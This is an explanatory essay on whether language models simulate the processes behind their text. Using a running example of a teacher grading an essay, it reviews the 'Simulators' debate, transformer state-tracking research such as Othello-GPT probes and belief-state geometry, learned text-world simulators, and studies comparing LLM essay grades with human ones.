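janus and Shanahan and colleagues differ a little over what they call the simulator. janus usually means the trained model, while the paper means the model together with the sampling and the user interface. janus also dislikes calling the model a role-player, since that suggests someone behind the mask who wants to play roles well. Such an agent might steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, and nothing in the training of a base model rewards that. The paper agrees that the simulator has no goals of its own. It takes no position on whether the network represents its characters internally. It isn't independent support for the essay, though,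 since janus has described it as presenting the same ideas again.

### An average over possible teachers

Nardo turns the idea of a superposition into a formula. Imagine a set of processes that could have written the text so far, such as different kinds of teacher. The thesis is that the model's prediction equals a weighted average of theirs:

p(next token | text) = sum over all processes s of P(s | text) × p(next token | text, s)

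P(s | text) is the weight of process s given the text so far. It is proportional to how common s was to begin with, multiplied by how probable s makes that text. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence.

Suppose that the text could come from a strict teacher or a lenient one, and that both are equally likely. The strict teacher writes a kind comment on an essay like this one with probability 0.2, and the lenient teacher with probability 0.6. The text now contains a kind comment. The weight of the lenient teacher becomes

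(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

Suppose also that the strict teacher gives the essay a B or better with probability 0.3 and the lenient one with probability 0.8, whatever comment they wrote. The prediction is then

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.675

Before the comment, the prediction was 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. The comment raised it by making the lenient teacher more likely, although neither teacher changed how they grade.

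If the real Mr. Pruitt wrote the comment, it is evidence about him, and a user should prefer 0.675 to 0.55. A comment generated by the model gives the user no new information about him. The model would generate a kind comment 40% of the time, raising the lenient teacher's weight to 0.75, and a critical one 60% of the time, lowering it to 0.33. The average weight is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.33 = 0.50, the same as before the comment.

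The formula has a weakness that Nardo calls the preferred decomposition problem. The table shows the probability of each combination of comment and grade in our example. A language model produces only the numbers in the last column.

| Comment and grade | From the strict teacher | From the lenient teacher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, B or better | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Kind, C or worse | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
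| Critical, B or better | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Critical, C or worse | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

We could get the same column from a single moody teacher who writes kind comments 40% of the time and grades more generously afterwards, or from four rigid teachers, one for each row, each of whom always writes the same comment and gives the same grade. We can split any probability distribution in many ways like this. Nardo accepts that the thesis is ill-defined, trivial or arbitrary without some reason to prefer one way of splitting it.

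One practical answer is to choose the split that lets people use what they already know. If a model generates a conversation between Caesar and Cicero, a historian of the late Roman Republic can probably predict it better than most people, which is a reason to describe it as a conversation between those two men. Nardo thinks this is good advice but hopes there is also some objective structure in the model that favours one description. The practical answer largely works for the grade. We know how strict and lenient teachers tend to treat other essays, so that split helps us predict what the model will do with a new one, while the split into four rigid teachers does not.

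### One teacher or many

In *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (2023), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that "simulation" suggests one particular world with one particular author, while a prediction covers everyone who might have written the text. His example is a news story that begins with John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. One of OpenAI's base models gave about a 90% probability that it came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Even a model that put the probability at 100% presumably couldn't identify which of the newspaper's writers wrote the story.

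A defender answered that the model simulates a distribution over worlds, which narrows as the prompt gives more information. Greenblatt agreed that this is what janus meant and called his own point narrow and pedantic, but maintained that people don't normally use "simulation" that way.

The two ideas are hard to distinguish using only finished texts. A conventional program could pick the strict or the lenient teacher at random and then simulate that teacher. It would produce a kind comment with a B or better 27% of the time, as in the table. A language model that follows the formula never picks a teacher. It produces a kind comment with probability 0.40 and then a B or better with probability 0.675, so it also produces the two together 27% of the time (0.40 × 0.675 = 0.27).

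The twenty-questions trick distinguishes a language model from a program that picks one teacher at the start. The trick is to keep the kind comment and generate only the grade again, many times. A program that had already picked its teacher would give a B or better in either 30% or 80% of the repeats, depending on which teacher it had picked. The language model would do so in 67.5%, which matches neither teacher.

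A reader who treats the output as a simulation of the real Mr. Pruitt may conclude from a wide spread of grades that he grades inconsistently, even if the grades vary mostly because many different teachers fit the description.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues against the idea that a model trained on human text learns to be like the humans who wrote it. His *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) points out that writing something is often much easier than predicting it. A person can multiply two large primes, then write the product followed by the primes. A model that reads the product has to factor it to predict the rest. People can also invent a nonsense word easily, but predicting which word would require extraordinary knowledge of their minds.

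Predicting mistakes also differs from making them. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his errors and reproduce them convincingly in her performance, without being as error-prone as he is. Mr. Pruitt, the teacher, can overlook a missing source because he is tired. A model predicting his grade has to estimate how likely he is to overlook it, which is a different and possibly harder task. Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as humans do, since the training task differs from the task of being a human. He concludes that they are neither imitators nor simulators.

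Much of Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with janus's essay, which he seems to reject. janus also wrote that something able to predict everyone would be more formidable than any of the people it predicts. Readers complained that Yudkowsky's examples show only that the training task is a prediction task, while his title and last line make a claim about what the trained models are. He later explained that he was answering people who thought a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. His argument works well against that view. It also counts against a literal reading of the exam analogy, in which a model can generate Mr. Pruitt only by going through his thoughts. It does not settle whether a learned rule moves the text forward.

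### What moves forward

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputes that part of the argument, and wrote in a review of the essay that its core thesis is wrong. He uses "simulator" in the strict sense, for something that predicts a system by applying a transition rule repeatedly, and he would be surprised if language models worked like that inside. He adds that much of the thinking a person does to play a film role isn't simulation either. An actor might read about the historical period, or solve a problem out of character and then adapt the solution to the part.

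One of his examples involves a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into it. Some web pages give a hash followed by the original text, although the person who made the page started with the text and computed the hash from it. A model that reads the hash can't predict the text by replaying what that person did, because the replay would have to start with the text the model is trying to predict.

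Graded essays have the same feature in a milder form. Many teachers write the grade at the top of the page and their comments below it, even though they read the essay and form their objections before choosing the grade. A model that continues such a page produces the grade first and the reasons afterwards, which may be the reverse of the order in which Mr. Pruitt worked.

Defenders of the essay replied that Habryka was criticising a claim it doesn't make. They said the essay treats the text as the state and adding a token as one step, and makes no claim about how the network computes the probabilities within that step. One defender suggested distinguishing a *behavioural* simulator, which imitates what a process produces, from a *procedural* simulator, which also imitates how the process works. This defender thought that base models at their best are clearly behavioural simulators and probably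 not procedural ones. janus later wrote that the essay mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things, and that people who find it controversial have mostly misunderstood it.

The weaker claim is easier to defend, but Habryka doubted that it is informative, because almost any system that feeds its results back into itself would count as a simulator. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, steps through possible future positions when it chooses a move, and calling it a simulator doesn't help us guess the move. Greenblatt raised a similar problem about the state. The ball's height and speed make a useful state because nothing else about its past matters. If the state is the whole text, nothing has been left out, and any random process has a state in that sense.

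The defenders' better answer is that the opening of a document influences whose behaviour a base model produces next, because its training rewarded matching whoever wrote the text. AlphaZero's training rewarded winning instead, so nobody can give it the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen and have it continue like Carlsen. On the point about the state, one defender conceded that characters don't exist purely in the text, so anyone who talks about simulacra is also relying on features they infer from the text.

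Another defender proposed predicting a base model's output by working out which real process most likely produced the text so far and expecting whatever that process would write next. He added that this rule is false if taken literally, since no model will factor a huge number just because the author knew the factors. Habryka objected that current models know more than any human, so no real author matches them. The defender replied that a base model finds it hard to combine kinds of knowledge that seldom occur in one person. A user who wants a rap about blood donation that is also careful about evidence may first have to write a prompt that makes such an author plausible. Both argued from experience with the models rather than from measurements, but their exchange shows that the weaker claim has testable consequences.

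Habryka also worried about what people conclude from the word "simulator". He had seen some argue that language models could never outperform humans, even on tasks where they already had, because they only simulate humans. The essay rejects that inference, but the word makes it tempting.

### Whether the word adds anything

Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that calling a model a "simulator" adds much to saying that it predicts which token would come next in its training data. She recommends thinking about what those data contain. In one of her examples, the prompt contains an introduction to a blog post about language models and a question about what the post says on the history of the field, but not the post itself. The model describes the post's contents anyway. Barnes suspects that this happens partly because web pages in the training data often lack an image or passage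 that the surrounding text discusses.

The grading prompt could fail in the same way. If a user forgets to paste in the essay, a real Mr. Pruitt would ask where it is. A base model may well give a grade anyway, since in many documents the essay is missing only because someone removed it before the page reached the training data. Asking what would come next in a document like this therefore predicts the model's output better than asking what the teacher would do.

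Defenders of the simulator framing accept that it yields no more accurate predictions than careful reasoning about next-token prediction. They value it because it helps people distinguish the model from the characters it simulates. People who think of the model only as a predictor may start to ask whether it wants to predict well, and they may mistake one character's failure for the limit of the model's abilities.

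*The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* gives a more general reply. The essay argues that if a machine for either of two tasks could be used to do the other with little extra work, asking which one the machine is "really" doing is meaningless. Predicting tokens and generating teachers' comments seem to be related in this way, since we can sample comments from the probabilities and estimate the probabilities by counting many sampled comments.

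But tasks seldom match so exactly, as one reader of that essay objected. Godot, a program for making video games, uses shortcuts to reproduce the usual look of light. We could call it a simulator of light in an ordinary room and never be wrong, but in a scene full of mirrors and translucent materials, the shortcuts give different results from the physics. Similarly, a model that generates convincing comments from Mr. Pruitt on ordinary essays might go wrong on a strange one, where it matters whether the model follows anything like his reasoning.

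Barnes's preferred description doesn't settle how the model reaches its predictions either. Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that calling an AI a "next-token predictor" mixes up levels of description. He writes that at the level where an AI predicts the next token, a human predicts the next piece of sensory data. Few people would think this fully explains how Mr. Pruitt reads an essay.

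### What the weaker thesis predicts about the grade

If the claim is only about text, the model is a rule for continuing documents, and Mr. Pruitt is a character in one of them. In that case, the simplest version of the grading prompt involves hardly any simulation. When a researcher reads off the probabilities after "Grade:", the model applies its rule once and its output isn't fed back into the prompt. This is not a rollout, just as one line of the falling-ball table is not a fall. When the model writes comments first, there is a rollout, but it imitates Mr. Pruitt's writing, not how he reads the essay. The toy grader updated his tiredness after every sentence, but here his tiredness is not in the state unless the text mentions it.

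The thesis can still be tested. Suppose someone puts the heading "Essays that failed, and why" above the description of Mr. Pruitt. He never sees the heading, and it doesn't change his standards or the essay, so the toy grader would still give the essay 74. If the thesis is right, a base model should move much of its probability to F, because documents with that heading mostly contain failed essays. If it responded only to facts about the teacher and the essay, it would be behaving more like a simulation of the man and less like a simulation of documents about him.

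The thesis also implies that the model should predict the grade a teacher would record, even when the essay deserves a different one. If the text shows that Mr. Pruitt never checks sources, an invented source should lower the predicted grade only a little, even if the model would spot the fake when asked to look for it. This prediction is about base models. The argument applies less directly to chat assistants, because later training adjusts them for purposes other than matching text.

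We can't infer from the thesis how accurate any of these predictions will be, because it describes what training rewards, and real models fall short of that by different amounts. A language model could be a simulator in janus's sense and still predict Mr. Pruitt's grades poorly.

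## Does the model work through the grading step by step?

The simulator argument treats the text as the state, so it doesn't settle what happens inside the network between "Grade:" and the letter that follows. The toy grader read five sentences and lowered its mark three times to reach 74. If a language model answers B straight away, any intermediate states or steps must be inside the network.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. A small one may have eight layers and a large one a hundred or so. For each token, every layer computes a new set of numbers, called activations, and can use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. Information therefore moves up the stack and forward through the text, never back down. Suppose the network computes in its twentieth layer that Mr. Pruitt has noticed the nap in chemistry. When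 it processes the next sentence, only the layers above the twentieth can use that result. If every update depended on the one before, a long essay would need more layers than the network has.

### A board inside the network

The best-known evidence that a network can hold a state comes from Othello, a board game in which players trap lines of their opponent's discs and flip them to their own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer, Othello-GPT, trained to continue lists of moves with legal moves. Its training data did not include the board or the rules.

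The researchers then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations after a move and predicts whether a particular square is black, white or empty. Training the probe doesn't change the network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the original probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network with random internal numbers. This comparison is needed because activations always carry some trace of the moves, so a probe can recover part of the board from any network.

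These probes were themselves small neural networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such a probe might compute the board itself from moves recorded in the activations. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, is less open to this objection, but the first linear probes did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because they were trained to classify squares as black or white, while Othello-GPT represents them as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes work well once researchers label the squares that way.

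*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison with a harder baseline, the accuracy one could reach by remembering where players had placed discs and ignoring that discs get turned over. With black and white labels, a linear probe was right 74.5% of the time, below the baseline. With "mine" and "theirs", it was right 98.6% of the time, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The activations therefore contain the results of turning discs over, which is the hard part of following a game.

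A network might still contain information that it never uses. To check this, the original researchers changed the activations so that the probe would read a different board, without changing the list of moves. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network uses its internal board to choose moves.

The state isn't perfect. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% by the 58th move. That network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. A version trained on championship games did much worse in a study by Vafa and others, which the paper cites. It could accept a move after one opening and reject the same move after a different opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small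 share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Experts play only a small part of the possible games, so that version could predict its training games well without reliably tracking the board.

Othello-GPT also can't be updating its board one move at a time, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers. If each layer applied one move to the board from the layer below, the network could track only the first eight moves. It must combine many moves at once, so it passes the test of state without going through the game move by move.

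Repeating the experiment for Mr. Pruitt would be hard because training a probe requires knowing the true state at each moment. The rules of Othello supply that state, but nobody has a record of how tired a real teacher was at each sentence, or what mark he had in mind halfway down the page. Researchers could train a network on essays marked by the toy grader and probe it for tiredness. But that would test whether a network can learn our invented rules, not what a language model learned about teachers from ordinary text.

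### Beliefs about a hidden process

A reader of Mr. Pruitt's marks can't see how tired he is, but can form a belief about it and revise that belief with each mark. Suppose he starts every evening fresh. After each essay he has a 20% chance of becoming tired, and once tired he stays tired for the rest of the evening. When fresh, he gives a high mark 30% of the time. When tired, he misses faults and gives a high mark 70% of the time.

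Before the second essay, the probability that he is fresh is 0.80. If that essay gets a high mark, the probability becomes

(0.80 × 0.3) ÷ (0.80 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 0.63

Before the third essay, the teacher has another chance to tire, so the probability that he isn't tired falls to 0.63 × 0.8 = 0.51. The probability of a high mark is now about 0.50, up from 0.38 for the second essay. To predict the marks as well as possible, a predictor has to keep track of how likely he is to be tired from essay to essay.

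*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers do this. The researchers generated sequences of letters from a process with three hidden states, trained a small transformer on them, and calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after each sequence. These beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and fitted the map again, the fractal disappeared.

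Shai and colleagues also tested whether the network needed these numbers only to predict the next letter. They used a second process with 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next letter and differ only in their predictions for later letters. The network represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched distances between next-letter predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So training a network only to predict the next token can produce a state that contains information about the more distant future.

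These processes were tiny compared with English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to a realistic case by hiding a process inside ordinary-looking prose. While a language model wrote documents, a program pushed its activations in one of eight directions, switching about every 20 tokens to one of the two neighbouring directions on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a new network on the documents and tried to identify the active direction from the new network's activations. The answer was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the documents had been made.

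Much of this success didn't depend on learning how the hidden process moves. A control network trained on documents in which the direction jumped at random, with no ring to learn, still reached about 52% on the same test. After a few tokens, the active direction can be inferred from the text. Similarly, a language model could recognise that a page of comments sounds tired without having tracked how the teacher became tired.

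Transformers also differ from our calculation in that they don't arrive at these beliefs by updating the previous one. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) traces how attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, builds up the belief. Cao and colleagues summarise research on such networks, which found that the networks add together small corrections from all the earlier tokens. The result is close to the right belief.

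### Getting the mark without the steps

The toy grader itself has a shortcut. Its tiredness depends only on how many sentences Mr. Pruitt has read, so we know in advance that it will be 3.2 at the second sentence of this essay and 3.8 at the fifth. We can therefore check all the sentences at the same time, count the faults whose visibility is higher than the tiredness at that point, and calculate

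95 − 7 × 3 = 74

This always gives the same mark as the original rules. A network that calculated it this way would still give the right mark if we changed Mr. Pruitt's severity or moved the essay in the pile, but it would never hold a "mark so far".

The shortcut works because noticing one fault doesn't affect whether the teacher notices the next. Suppose instead that each fault he notices puts him on alert and each sentence without faults relaxes him. His reading of the fourth sentence then depends on what happened at the third. But we can still work out how each sentence would affect him, both if he arrived alert and if he arrived relaxed. We then combine the results for the first and second sentences, and for the third and fourth, then combine those two pairs, and so on. Each round doubles the number of sentences a result covers, so 100 sentences take seven rounds instead of 100 steps.

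Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can do this for any process with a fixed, finite set of states. The number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and for a large class of processes it doesn't need to grow at all. One example is working out whether a light is on or off after many flips of a switch, because a network can count the flips and check whether the total is odd.

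The proof shows only that shortcuts exist, so Liu and colleagues also tested whether transformers learn them through training. They trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 such processes, using sequences of 100 steps. The best run on every process was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. But on the switch problem, accuracy fell when the sequences were longer or contained unusually many or few flips. The errors on unusual numbers of flips are what one would expect if the network counts flips and those totals were rare in training. Older networks that update a single state at every token stayed perfectly accurate in both cases.

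In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models that had learned to follow shuffles of three or five objects. They replaced some of the models' activations with those from a different shuffle and checked which replacements changed the answer. Some models combined neighbouring moves in a tree, like the pairs of sentences above. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a similar tree for the rest. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of the models.

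Those models had been trained specifically for the task. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary pretrained models reading plain English. A typical text lists the contents of seven boxes, moves some objects around and ends with "Box 1 contains the". If a model kept a running record, its activations at that point should show where every object is. Probes for the whole record were right less than 30% of the time about objects that the text had mentioned. Probes for the contents of the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models apparently gather information from the relevant sentences all at once, after the text names the box. They also don't process the changes to that box in order, layer by layer.

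This method causes mistakes that a program keeping a list for each box wouldn't make. When the text says that someone removed an object from a box, the model attaches a sort of tag that makes it less likely to name that object, whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues used this to predict errors that existing tests had missed, then confirmed them.

A transformer needs a running record less than a person does, because it can look back at any earlier word. Mr. Pruitt has to remember his impression of the first paragraph when he reads the last one, while a model that reaches "Grade:" can draw on the whole essay and the description of him together. Unlike the box prompt, the grading prompt states before the essay that a grade will follow, so the model could begin to judge each sentence as it comes. The box experiment couldn't show whether models do this, since its question came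 last.

Shortcuts have limits even in the strongest models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks problems by the kind of change the model has to follow. In the easier kinds, a variable is set directly to a new value, as in x = 4. In a harder kind, the new value depends on the old one, as in x = x + 5, and in the hardest, variables exchange values. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the easier kinds. On the two harder kinds, their accuracy dropped steeply as the sequences grew longer, and on the hardest problems it fell almost to zero. Taking 7 points off the mark so far is a change like x = x + 5. Five sentences are far too few to cause errors, but a whole evening's marking, in which each essay affects how the teacher reads the next, might be long enough to cause them.

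For a grade produced at once, then, the evidence makes an internal state possible and step-by-step grading unlikely.

### Writing the steps down

A model that writes before it answers can also keep a state in the text it generates. Each token goes back into the first layer, so every layer can use a result that took all the layers to compute. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives this as the reason written reasoning lets transformers solve problems that need too many sequential steps for a single pass.

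Liu and colleagues found the same benefit when they trained transformers to write out each state before computing the next. They also biased the models toward recent tokens, which makes a network more likely to work from the state it has just written. These models stayed perfectly accurate on the longer and more unusual sequences where the shortcuts had failed.

A model could also grade the essay this way, writing down a running mark like the toy grader's after each sentence. Anyone could then read the state and follow the steps. But these would be the steps of one way of grading, and Mr. Pruitt may grade quite differently.

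It's harder to tell whether the written steps produce the grade. The essay stays in the prompt, so the model can base the grade directly on the essay and give the comments little weight. In the invented example from the first section, a B was much less likely after critical comments than after friendly ones. A gap like that would show that the comments affect the grade, because the prompt is the same in every run and only the words the model happened to draw differ.

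But it wouldn't show that the stated reasons matter. Perhaps any harsh paragraph would have lowered the grade, whatever it objected to. To test this, one could replace the objection about the nap with an equally harsh but irrelevant one and regenerate only the grade. If a B stays just as unlikely, the model was responding to the tone. In the version with running marks, one could lower the mark after the second sentence by 10 points and see whether the final mark also drops by 10.

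The experiments above only partly support the claim that written reasoning reveals how a model reached its answer. They show that writing can help the model reach it, most clearly when a single pass would fail. Grading a short essay isn't such a case, because the model can also give a grade without writing comments. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o's scores became much less spread out after a brief explanation. This fits the idea that the score follows from the text, but it doesn't show whether the explanation lists the considerations that decided the score. A model's comments are therefore a poor guide to why it predicted a C, unless someone has also tested what happens when the comments change.

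The same doubt applies to teachers' comments, since some teachers in Brimi's study may have picked the letter first. If Mr. Pruitt picks a grade and then looks for reasons, a model that computes the C before it writes the comments would follow his steps more closely than one that reasons its way to the grade.

### Predicting one state after another

Some researchers test state and steps directly by giving a model a complete description of a situation and asking it to describe the next one. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) did this with 31 text games about everyday science. In one example, the player turns on a tap above a cup. The model must return a list of all the objects and their properties, with the tap now on and the cup full of water.

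The researchers tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When something in the game really changed, its best accuracy was 59.9%. It was better at the direct effects of an action, such as the tap being on (77.1% at best), than at what the world then does by itself, such as the cup filling (49.7%). If a simulation needs ten correct steps in a row and each has the same independent chance of success, the probability of getting through is

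0.599¹⁰ = 0.006

or less than 1%. Wang and colleagues calculated this figure and did not run the ten steps. Their test gave GPT-4 the true state before every prediction, so it never had to build on its own mistakes. The formula is also hard on people. On a selection of difficult cases, four of the researchers were right 80% of the time, and 0.8¹⁰ is only about 0.11.

In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) later trained a very small model, with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, by rewarding it for correct predictions on the same games. Its overall accuracy rose from 7.1% to 63.2%, close to GPT-4's 64.8%. The overall figure overstates how well the model predicts changes, because in many of the cases nothing changes. The small model got 83.7% of those right, but only 33.8% of the cases with a change, where GPT-4 got 51.6%.

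Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had more success in other text environments. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on tens of thousands of recorded sessions from each of ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (simple science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (an online shop). They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

They also ran whole sessions in which an AI agent tried to complete a task inside the trained model, and the model generated every response to the agent's actions. The researchers then repeated those actions in the real environment. The last column of the table is the success rate of these repeated actions divided by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start. A value of 1 means that planning inside the model did not lower the agents' success rate. We calculated the third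 column ourselves from the second.

| Environment | One step exactly right | Ten in a row, if errors are independent | Success of replayed actions, relative to real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 99% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 87% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 3% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 10% | 0.67 |

In TextWorld, the calculation predicts almost certain failure, but the replayed actions worked nearly as well as those from real sessions. One reason is that the same situation can be described in several ways, so many of the "errors" were differences in wording that caused no problems later. The tasks were also easy (the agents completed 99% of them in the real environment), and a task can succeed even if some details are wrong. Single-step accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a whole simulation unless we know which errors matter.

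The more serious problem was in WebShop, where the model had to make up search results for a shop whose stock it couldn't know, and these drifted away from the real shop's results. When the researchers started a session with real search results, the figure for one of the agents rose from 0.56 to almost 1.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. The Qwen Team trained models on more than 10 million recorded sessions with software tools, computer terminals, websites and phones. The models reason in writing before they predict what the environment will return. The largest scored 58.71 out of 100 on the team's benchmark, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Another AI model gave these scores by comparing each prediction with the real response, so they aren't percentages of correct predictions. Every model did worst at predicting the results of web searches, where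 the best score was 37.82.

Learned simulations are thus most reliable when fixed rules decide what happens next and the model has seen them applied many thousands of times. A teacher's evening of grading is more like the online shop, because much of what decides the next mark isn't in the text and there is no large collection of recorded states to train on.

### How small errors spoil a long text

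A model can also fail over many steps even when each of its predictions is nearly perfect. Greenblatt's example in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* is a good language model with an added token that never occurs in real text. The modified model gives this token a probability of 1% at every step and, once the token has appeared, repeats it forever.

As a predictor, the altered model is almost as good as before. The probability of each real token shrinks by one hundredth, which raises the average penalty in training by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. But the probability that a generated text of 1,000 tokens contains the stray token is

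1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99996

so nearly every long text is ruined. The model could do anything at all after the stray token without making its predictions on real text any worse, because real text never contains that token.

Greenblatt uses this to argue against janus's claim that training pushes a model towards simulations that are indistinguishable from real text. A perfect predictor would generate perfect text, but a very good one might not. He notes that base models often get stuck repeating themselves when they generate long texts, though he isn't sure they do so for this reason.

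The effect on Mr. Pruitt's grade depends on how one asks for it. Reading off the probabilities after "Grade:" takes a single step, and dividing each letter's probability by the total for the five letters removes the stray token completely. If the model first wrote a 60-token paragraph of comments, the paragraph would contain the stray token 45% of the time. Real models make subtler errors, and some are harmless, such as a misspelt word in the comments. A more serious error would be to write early on that Mr. Pruitt was charmed by the story about chemistry, because the rest of the comments and the grade would then have to fit a teacher who was charmed.

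## Predicting the teacher or judging the essay

Outcome match is the simplest of the four tests, since only the final grade matters. Researchers have often compared language models' grades with human grades. Most gave the model an essay, usually with a marking scheme, and asked what mark the essay deserved, not what mark a person would give it.

Judging an essay and predicting the grade a teacher will give it are different tasks, and only the second calls for simulating the teacher. Suppose Mr. Pruitt gives the essay on school hours a C and his colleague Ms. Ortega gives it a B. A model that predicts each teacher's grade can be right about both, but a model that judges the essay produces a single grade, which can match at most one of theirs.

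Judging the essay still gives some information about the teacher's grade, because teachers agree to some extent on which essays are better. Ms. Ortega's own grade is a fair guess at Mr. Pruitt's even if she never thinks about him. A model can therefore do reasonably well at outcome match without simulating anybody, and studies of judging show roughly how well.

### Agreement on five essays

Researchers measure agreement in several ways that can give opposite impressions. In this invented example, a teacher and a language model mark the same five essays. An A starts at 90, a B at 80, a C at 70 and a D at 60.

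| Essay | Teacher | Model | Model plus 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 (A) | 78 (C) | 89 (B) |
| 2 | 85 (B) | 72 (C) | 83 (B) |
| 3 | 78 (C) | 66 (D) | 77 (C) |
| 4 | 72 (C) | 64 (D) | 75 (C) |
| 5 | 60 (D) | 55 (F) | 66 (D) |

Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. For each essay, we subtract the teacher's average (78) from the teacher's mark and the model's average (67) from the model's mark, then multiply the two differences. The five products add up to 456. The largest total possible for marks with these spreads is 457.6, so the correlation is 456 ÷ 457.6 = 0.996, where 1 is perfect. The model also puts the essays in exactly the teacher's order.

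Exact agreement, the share of essays that get the same grade from the model and the teacher, is zero here, mainly because the model marks 11 points lower on average. Correlation doesn't reflect this difference, because subtracting 11 points from every mark leaves the correlation unchanged. If we add 11 points to each of the model's marks, four of the five letter grades match. The best essay still gets a B because the model's marks are also closer together than the teacher's.

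Exact agreement can mislead too. A program that gave every essay 78 wouldn't distinguish good essays from bad ones, but it would match two of the five letter grades, and its average error would be 9.6 points, compared with 11 for the model.

Many studies therefore use quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. It compares the average squared gap between paired grades with the gap that would result from pairing the same grades at random. If an A counts as 4 and an F as 0, the average squared gap in the table is 1.6, and random pairing would give 3.04. So

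kappa = 1 − 1.6 ÷ 3.04 = 0.47

The program that gives everyone a C gets a kappa of 0.

### How well models judge essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 English-language school essays. The prompts contained a marking scheme but no information about the human markers, so the task was to judge the essays. The Brazilian collection doesn't record who marked which essay, so nobody could have used it to test whether the models can predict a particular marker's grades.

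On the Brazilian essays, every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, but the models differed widely in severity. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above the human scores on average, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below them. The two models were 219 points apart, although their correlations were nearly the same (0.50 and 0.53). Two trained people had marked each of the English essays, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale. The harshest and mildest models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale. Eleven models are more likely than two people to include an extreme case, but on a measure that allows for this, the models' spread was still 8 to 15 times that of the human markers.

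How strictly a model grades also changes between versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. A model that happened to be as strict as Mr. Pruitt could stop matching his grades after an update.

Severity is the easiest error to correct. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate how far each model was off on average, then subtracted that amount from its marks on other essays. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) fell from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the models disagreed with the human markers about particular essays. The teachers Starch studied in 1913 also differed in more than severity.

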